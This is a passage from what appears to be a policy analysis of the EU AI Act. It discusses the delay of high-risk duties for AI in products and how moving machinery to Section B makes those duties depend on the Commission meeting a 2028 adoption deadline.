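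Another objection is the delay. The AI Act's duties for AI in products were originally due in August 2027, and the new date is a year later. The European Union also postponed the duties for AI in other products, citing late standards and unprepared national authorities, so moving machinery to Section B did not cause the delay. But the move makes machinery depend on the Commission finishing on time. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to send its text to the Parliament and the Council by early April 2028, because they have two months to object and can extend this by another two. If the Commission is late, the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to machinery in the meantime.
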